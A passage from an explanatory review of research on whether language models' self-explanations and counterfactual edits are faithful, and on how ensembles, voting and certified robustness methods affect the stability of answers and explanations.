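- whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 inputs)
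- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 inputs)

They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. For valid edits, they then calculated

excess distance = size of the model's edit − size of the smallest edit that works

Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 24-year-old but would predict a high one from age 30, and no smaller edit involving education would change the prediction. Changing the age to 45 is valid, but it overshoots by 15 years. Ages in the dataset span 79 years and age is one of two features, so the excess distance is (15/79)/2, or about 0.09. Changing the age to 26 is a smaller edit, but it is invalid because the prediction stays the same.

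The models made both kinds of error, depending on the request. When the researchers asked for any edit that would change the answer, 97 percent of edits in the income task were valid, and o3's were always valid in all three tasks. But o3's average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset in 46 percent of cases. This answer is correct but uninformative, because it doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

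When the researchers asked for the smallest edit, average validity in the income task fell to 36 percent because most edits were too small to change the answer. The edits that worked were close to minimal, with o3's average excess distance at 0.01 to 0.02. The table shows how often four of the models found an edit of exactly the minimum size, in percent, first when asked for any edit and then when asked for the smallest.

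| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.3 → 26.2 | 0 → 23.9 | 0 → 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.7 → 31.1 | 0 → 11.2 | 0 → 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.0 → 20.7 | 0 → 9.5 | 0 → 9.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 → 8.8 | 0 → 7.3 | 0 → 10.9 |

Across all seven models and three tasks, the average was 2.9 percent for any edit and 14.9 percent for the smallest.

### Why models misjudge their own boundaries

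Unstable answers could have caused these failures, since an edit near the border between two answers might work in one run and fail in the next. To check this, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B and sampled at temperature 1. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the border, and of the edits that had originally failed, 91 percent failed under all 50 wordings.

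Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures either, at least for the reasoning models. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was right every time and GPT-4.1 was right 72 percent of the time.

The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B suggests another cause. In the 30 samples the researchers read, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the edited case. It often referred to the classifier as if it were a separate system it couldn't examine. When the model was given a step-by-step plan that included predicting its own answers, validity in the house price task rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting how it would answer in a separate conversation.

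The tasks were artificially simple, with two to four features. Mayne and colleagues expect worse results on realistic inputs, where the smallest edit is harder to find. All seven models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Edits to real text

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) extends the test to ordinary text and a wide range of model sizes, using ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse its own label, then classified the edited version. One task was to judge film reviews, and the other was to decide whether a text implies a given statement. The table shows how often the edit reversed the label for eight of the models.

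| Model | Film reviews | Implied statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94% | 94% |

Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that success rises by an average of about 12 percentage points each time the model doubles in size, but the gains level off. Llama's success on film reviews rose by only 2.5 points between the 8 and 70 billion parameter models, a difference of about three doublings.

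Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but they tested no model below 27 billion parameters and set a harder standard. Kalyvas and colleagues could only measure how close the edited text was to the original, not whether a smaller edit would have worked, because nobody can list every possible edit of a film review. In their illustration, a model rewrites a review of a "dull, predictable" film that fails to engage its audience, so that the film becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The label changes, but so does nearly every descriptive word, and replacing fewer might have been enough.

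They also prompted the model to list the words that had caused its label and then change only those. This prompt produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. It also produced the edits that best matched the words people had marked as evidence in 15 of 20. These edits look like better explanations, but they changed the answer more often than the basic prompt's edits in 11 combinations and less often in 9, including both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. With Qwen2.5 72B, the share of edits that changed the answer on film reviews fell from 94 to 83 percent.

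Software can guard against such errors by running the model on the proposed edit before showing it to anyone. One extra run is enough to reject most edits that fail, but it doesn't show whether a smaller edit would work.

### Do explanations help anyone predict the model?

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's answers even if it doesn't specify exactly when an answer would change. If a model's explanation is that a patient's age raised its estimate of risk, a reader can expect a lower estimate for a younger patient without knowing at what age the answer would change. Researchers test whether explanations help in this way by showing observers a question and the model's answer, then asking them to predict its answer to a related question, with and without the explanation.

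In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge and some inference. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Some follow-up questions replaced a key term with a related one, changed "all" to "some" or added a fact. Language models wrote the other follow-up questions. Two other models acted as judges, and 28 people took part in a smaller test with only GPT-4's explanations.

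| Observer | Gain in accuracy from the explanation |
|---|---|
| Weaker model judge | 30 to 32 points |
| Stronger model judge | 15 to 16 points |
| People | 2 points (from 61.4% to 63.4%) |

The ranges cover explanations written as a chain of thought and explanations written after the answer. Both kinds helped about equally. The explanations also made the judges less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. This helped most when that answer was wrong and language models had written the follow-up question.

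The judges' scores may have risen so much partly because explanations led them to answer more often. People had to guess every time, but the judges could apparently decline to predict, and a refusal counted as an error. On one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 percent of the time without an explanation, which is worse than guessing yes or no at random.

For people, the 2-point gain is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some gave up a correct prediction after reading a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question. The model judges are also a poor guide to how people would respond, since their predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time.

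*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides stronger evidence on newer models. It covers 18 of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair came from real records and differed in at most two features. Five other models acted as observers. The benefit of the explanations is the share of possible improvement that they achieved:

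gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent achieves 9 of the 30 percentage points still available, which counts as a gain of 30 percent. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. By subject, they ranged from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes.

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, regardless of its source. The researchers therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

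| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every family, the model's own explanation helped observers more than the other model's did, which the researchers interpret as a sign of self-knowledge. But the other model's explanation gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what observers gained was information that an outsider could supply by reasoning about the case, and only a small part was specific to the model that gave the answer.

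Unstable answers account for some of the remaining errors, because nobody can reliably predict a model whose answer to the same question varies. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an ideal observer who always predicted the model's most common answer. The ideal gain was 78 percent for Qwen3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 36 and 35 percent in practice. More consistent answers would help, but most of the shortfall has other causes.

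In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. These were ordinary variations of a case, so someone who searched for questions on which an explanation misleads could probably find failures more often.

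## Do ensembles and voting make answers and explanations more stable?

Voting makes answers and explanations more repeatable, but it makes them more accurate only when the voters tend to make different mistakes. Language models often make the same ones. In one test, nine models were worth only about two independent votes. A vote over randomly altered inputs can come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for the changes that the proof covers. An attack can still succeed by fooling most of the voters.

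### Independent and shared errors

An ensemble combines several results into one, usually by a vote or an average. The results can come from separately trained copies of a model, repeated samples from one model, altered versions of one input, or different settings of the method used to analyse the model. Each choice averages out a different kind of variation. For example, repeated samples from one model will not correct a mistake that model makes every time.

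If nine voters each answer 80 percent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 98 percent of questions. If all nine miss the same questions, the majority is right on 80 percent, the same as a single voter.

A vote can also make a wrong answer more stable. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60 percent of samples and another in 40 percent, and its wrong answers to each question are always the same. Taking the majority of nine samples raises accuracy on the first question to 73 percent and lowers it on the second to 27 percent. On either question, two single samples agree 52 percent of the time, while two majority votes agree 61 percent of the time.

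### Trained copies that may decline to answer

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained hundreds of copies of small networks on each of seven datasets, five tabular and two image. The copies for each dataset differed only in the random seed or in a single missing training example. On German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, 24 copies with different seeds gave conflicting predictions for 57 percent of the test applicants. On the other datasets, the figure was 4 to 10 percent.

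Their remedy, a selective ensemble, gives an answer only if the vote is clear. It counts the votes for the two leading labels and calculates how often a split at least that uneven would occur if both labels were equally likely. For ten votes,

9 to 1: p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 0.021

8 to 2: p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 0.109

At the 5 percent significance level, an ensemble of ten copies answers after a 9 to 1 vote but abstains after an 8 to 2 vote. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.063. With twenty copies, a 15 to 5 vote is enough for an answer.

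For any input, the ensemble has at most a 5 percent chance of returning a label other than the one training produces most often. In the experiments, no two selective ensembles ever gave conflicting answers. With ten or more copies, they abstained on 1 to 5 percent of inputs in most cases. The exception was German Credit, where ensembles of ten copies abstained on 29 percent of applicants when the seed varied. An ordinary vote on that dataset was right for 74.6 percent of applicants, but the selective ensemble was right for only 57.6 percent because it abstained so often. The 5 percent bound doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since the label training produces most often may be wrong.

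The copies' explanations differed too. Black and colleagues used gradients to list the five most important features for each applicant. On German Credit, two copies' lists for the same applicant had just over one feature in common on average, hardly more than one copy's lists for two different applicants. On a dataset of people's incomes, two copies' lists had about four features in common.

Gradients can vary this much because a label depends only on whether the model's score is above or below zero. One can shift any bounded, continuous function with well-behaved slopes up or down in each single-label region until its sign matches that label. The resulting classifier gives the original labels but has the gradients of the unrelated function, except near the borders between regions. Averaging the copies' gradients made explanations steadier, and ensembles agreed about twice as well as single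 copies on the main measures.

None of these networks was a language model.

### Majority votes over repeated samples

Voting over repeated samples needs no retraining. In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes several chains of thought and the software returns the most common final answer. The samples have to differ for the vote to be useful, and greedy decoding on a deterministic server would make them identical.

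*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. For example, a correct answer that appears in 40 percent of samples beats three wrong answers that appear in 20 percent each.

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, voting over more samples makes the correct answer less likely to win. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama 3 8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57 percent of questions for Qwen and 66 percent for Llama.

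Those shares are less alarming than they sound, because both models were usually wrong on these questions. When a model's most common answer is wrong, a large vote almost always lowers the chance of choosing the right one. The count includes small chances that fell to zero as well as the worst losses, of 46 and 47 percentage points.

Agreement between samples was a poor indicator of whether an answer was right. On the questions where samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama. Bahuguna also tried voting on all 64 samples only when the first eight disagreed. This used about a third fewer samples but barely changed accuracy.

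Reasoning affects voting in two opposite ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, so that the weights stayed the same. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two wrong samples give the same answer:

Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ the number that give the wrong answer a. If the wrong samples are 12, 12, 12 and 15, the chance is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5.

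Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, which made errors harder to outvote. But reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500, where voting over eight samples corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

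Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers the models seemed more confident in, but none of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model reliably beat a plain majority vote.

Rewording the question for each vote may not help much. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, the most common answer across all paraphrases was usually no more accurate than the answer to the original wording. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes earlier work in which varying the inputs left the errors just as correlated.

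### Different models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same errors, even when they come from different companies and have different training data and designs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

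Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, they count as sharing an error. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline for agreement.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

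where k is the number of voters and φ the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

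Other tests point the same way:

- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) puts the value of five models at about 1.6 votes.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among people.

Even weak correlation between voters limits the benefit of a large panel. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters reduce random scatter in the vote only about as much as ten independent voters would. This calculation doesn't measure the vote's accuracy.

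Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, though this figure may be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed. The table compares the vote's accuracy with the best member's, in percent. The first three rows are Kohli's tests of how sentences relate.

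| Test | Voters | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

Voting was clearly better than choosing a model at random, beating the average member by 4.5 points on MNLI and by almost 10 on Colombian law. Both papers conclude that voting doesn't help, but that is true only for someone who already knows which model is best, and finding that out requires a test with known answers.

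For 98.4 percent of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but voting didn't show which one. Letting a second model overrule the vote doesn't clearly solve this. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that doing so can improve a weaker model's results, but finds no advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

A unanimous panel of models is also less reliable than it would be if the models made independent errors. When Kohli's nine models all agreed on an MNLI question, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Kohli counted the majority answer from 100 people as correct, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of these shared errors may be reasonable readings.

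### Averaging explanations or explaining the average

To explain an ensemble's answer, one can either explain each member separately and average the explanations, or explain the ensemble as a single model.

If an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, applying leave-one-out to the ensemble gives the same scores as applying it to each member and averaging the results. Suppose deleting "wonderful" lowers one member's confidence by 0.3 and another's by 0.1. The ensemble's confidence falls by 0.2, which is the average of the two scores. The same holds for gradients. The results can differ if the ensemble votes on labels, or if the explanation method does more than add and subtract the model's outputs.

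Averaging models and averaging their explanations give different results for global importance, which measures how much worse a model predicts across a dataset without a given variable. For global importance, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* for explaining the averaged model. If the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, but their average prediction of 10 has no error. Averaging predictions before measuring importance therefore removes some of the individual models' errors, whereas averaging the importance scores reduces random variation but keeps those errors.

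Paillard and colleagues found that this gave more accurate importance scores, particularly for flexible models, and applied the method to protein data from the UK Biobank. But they wanted to learn which variables matter in the world, not why a model gave a particular answer.

Whether to explain a particular answer with an ensemble or a single model depends on which one produced it. An explanation of an ensemble can be faithful to a bank's decision if the bank used that ensemble. If the bank used a single copy of the model, an explanation averaged over 100 copies will be steadier but will describe a system the bank doesn't use.

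It is also possible to average several explanation methods for one model. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, justify this with an identity:

average error of the methods = error of the averaged explanation + spread of the methods around it

Here each error is a squared distance from the true explanation. The spread can't be negative, so the averaged explanation is at least as accurate as a typical method, though it may be worse than the best one. The argument assumes that every method estimates the same true explanation, which is doubtful for methods that measure different things, such as the slope of the output and the effect of deleting a word.

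Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, combine explanations to make them less sensitive to small changes in the input.

### Votes that come with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing creates many random variants of an input, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, no change to the original input within a certain distance, called the radius, can alter the result.

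A simple version for text deletes each word with probability p. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability pʳ, a variant has lost all of them, and the attack has no effect on it. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. If the leading label has a share q, it keeps its majority as long as

q − (1 − pʳ) > 1/2, or pʳ > 1.5 − q

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.95, pʳ must exceed 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, the radius is five, which means that replacing any five words with any others can't change the label. RS-Del, a 2023 method by Huang and colleagues, extends the guarantee to inserted and deleted words.

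This is much easier to apply to a large network than the logical guarantees described earlier, because it only requires running the model. But a variant keeps only a tenth of the words on average, so the model would have to classify a 20-word review from about two of them, and few reviews would get a 95 percent vote. Deleting fewer words makes the classifier more accurate but the radius smaller. The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to the model on its own. Because q is estimated from a limited number of variants, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

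In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a set of important features and hide all other features from the model. They call the explanation stable if revealing up to r more features leaves the model's answer unchanged. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph that were enough for an image model to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more parts changed the answer to "coral reef".

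An earlier method, MuS, guarantees this kind of stability by averaging the model's predictions over randomly masked inputs. Its guarantees tend to cover few additional features, and strong smoothing makes the model less accurate. Jin and colleagues instead estimate a stability rate:

stability rate = share of additions of up to r features that leave the answer unchanged

To estimate the rate within ε with confidence 1 − δ, they need

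N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. About 740 are enough for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, however large the model is. They also proved that mild smoothing raises a lower limit on the stability rate.

This rate describes the average case. If all 740 additions leave the answer unchanged, harmful ones must be rare, but an attacker may still find one. Their theorem for "hard" stability is supposed to cover every addition, but it also only limits how often a random addition changes the answer.

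Both kinds of stability also concern the model's answer, not the scores. They would allow a reworded input to get completely different word scores.

### Voting on the parts of a circuit

The circuit that a search finds can change with the sample of prompts. To address this, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, vote on every part. They delete each example with a fixed probability, run the search on those that remain and repeat this 1,000 times. With a threshold of 90 percent, for example, the method includes connections that appear in more than 90 percent of the runs and excludes those that appear in fewer than 10 percent. It abstains on the rest and leaves them out of the circuit too.

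Random deletion works here as it does for text, so the same formula gives a radius, which is now the number of examples that someone may add, remove or replace. The researchers tested the method on image networks and on GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG to search for circuits. On the task of naming the recipient, the certified circuit contained 12.9 percent of GPT-2's connections and the ordinary one 30 percent, and both completed all the test prompts correctly. On two other tasks, the certified circuits were 38 and 75 percent smaller than the ordinary ones.

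The proof doesn't fully support the theorem, which states that a certified connection remains certified after any permitted edit. The proof shows only that the majority for or against the connection can't flip. The connection's share of the runs could still fall from 91 to 60 percent after an edit, and a new search would then leave it out.

The largest radii are also doubtful. The GPT-2 searches used 100 prompts per task. The radius was 8 or 9 edits with a deletion rate of 0.95, and 42 to 59 with a rate of 0.99. At the higher rate, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 percent of runs should keep none. A connection could then be selected in the required 85 to 95 percent of runs only if the search also selected it in runs without prompts. If the software replaced those empty runs with new ones, the formula's probabilities would no longer be correct.

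On images, the certified circuits scored far higher than the networks that contain them. On one set of difficult photographs, the circuits were right 94 percent of the time and the whole network 7 percent. These scores don't show that the circuits are better at telling classes apart, because the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, and a circuit that gave that class as its answer to every picture would score 100 percent.

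CIRCUS varies the settings of the analysis instead of the examples. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, starts from a graph of how features influence one another as a model answers a single prompt. The analyst removes weak features and weak connections, using one threshold for each. CIRCUS does this with several pairs of thresholds and scores each connection:

s(e) = share of settings under which connection e remains

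The consensus circuit consists of the connections that appear at every setting. If the settings simply ran from strict to lenient, the consensus would be the circuit from the strictest one. Parekh avoids this by combining strict thresholds for features with lenient ones for connections, and vice versa.

The tests used 50 short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B and 20 on Llama 3.2 1B. The consensus circuits were about one-fortieth the size of the set of all connections that survived at least one setting. With nine settings, they kept 81 percent of the total influence in Gemma and 89 percent in Llama.

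To test whether the selected features matter, Parekh copied their activations from one prompt into another with a different answer. This moved the output towards the first prompt's answer by 19.4 on average. Copying the same number of random features moved it by 6.8, and copying every feature that survived at least one setting moved it by 34.2. CIRCUS has no formal guarantee, and its scores depend on which thresholds the analyst tries.

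A vote can also hide real differences between prompts, such as the almost separate circuits that Wu and colleagues found for different sentence templates. If half the examples follow one template and half another, connections specific to either template may appear in too few runs to pass the vote, so Certified Circuits would keep only the connections that the two circuits share. CIRCUS avoids this by analysing one prompt at a time, but its vote can't show whether another prompt would use a different circuit.

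### Attacks that work on most of the voters

Suppose three copies of a model classify a film review by majority vote, and each copy's answer is reversed by three of 1,000 possible typing errors. If those three errors are random and independent for each copy, there is only about a 3 percent chance that at least one of the 1,000 errors reverses two copies' answers, and so the vote. If all the copies share the same three errors, the vote is as easy to reverse as one copy's answer.

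Maloyan proved that a vote withstands every permitted change if more than half the members give the same label and each of them keeps it under all such changes. Shared weaknesses make this condition harder to meet.

Ivankay and colleagues found that attacks on explanations partly transfer between text classifiers. Transfer between explanation methods may be weaker. Rieger and Hansen edited images to change the explanation from one gradient-based method and found that the edits affected another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, much less. They then averaged three methods and attacked the average directly. The average was harder to manipulate than any single method, even though the attacker knew the network's weights and which methods it combined.

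That is encouraging, but the main test used 100 images and one image network, and the attacker could change only the images, not the network's weights. Rieger and Hansen note that when an attacker can change the weights, as in a 2019 attack by Heo and colleagues, the manipulation carries over to all the explanation methods they considered. Averaging explanations from several methods is therefore weak protection against a dishonest model owner, who can change the weights.

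Ensemble defences for image classifiers have a poor record against attackers who know about them. He, Wei and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker who targets several weak defences together can defeat the combination. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke Pang and colleagues' defence, which trained the members of an ensemble to differ from one another.

Abstention can also help an attacker who only wants to block a decision. In a selective ensemble of ten, changing one copy's vote can turn a 9 to 1 result into 8 to 2, making the system abstain.

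A valid certificate rules out every attack within its stated set of changes, including attacks not yet invented, but it doesn't cover changes outside that set. A certificate for changes of up to five words doesn't cover a sixth edit or an inserted paragraph of instructions. The stability rate of Jin and colleagues applies to revealing more features of the same input, but not to rewording the input. A certified circuit's radius is the number of edits allowed to the examples used to find the circuit, so it doesn't apply to a different search method or a retrained copy of the model.
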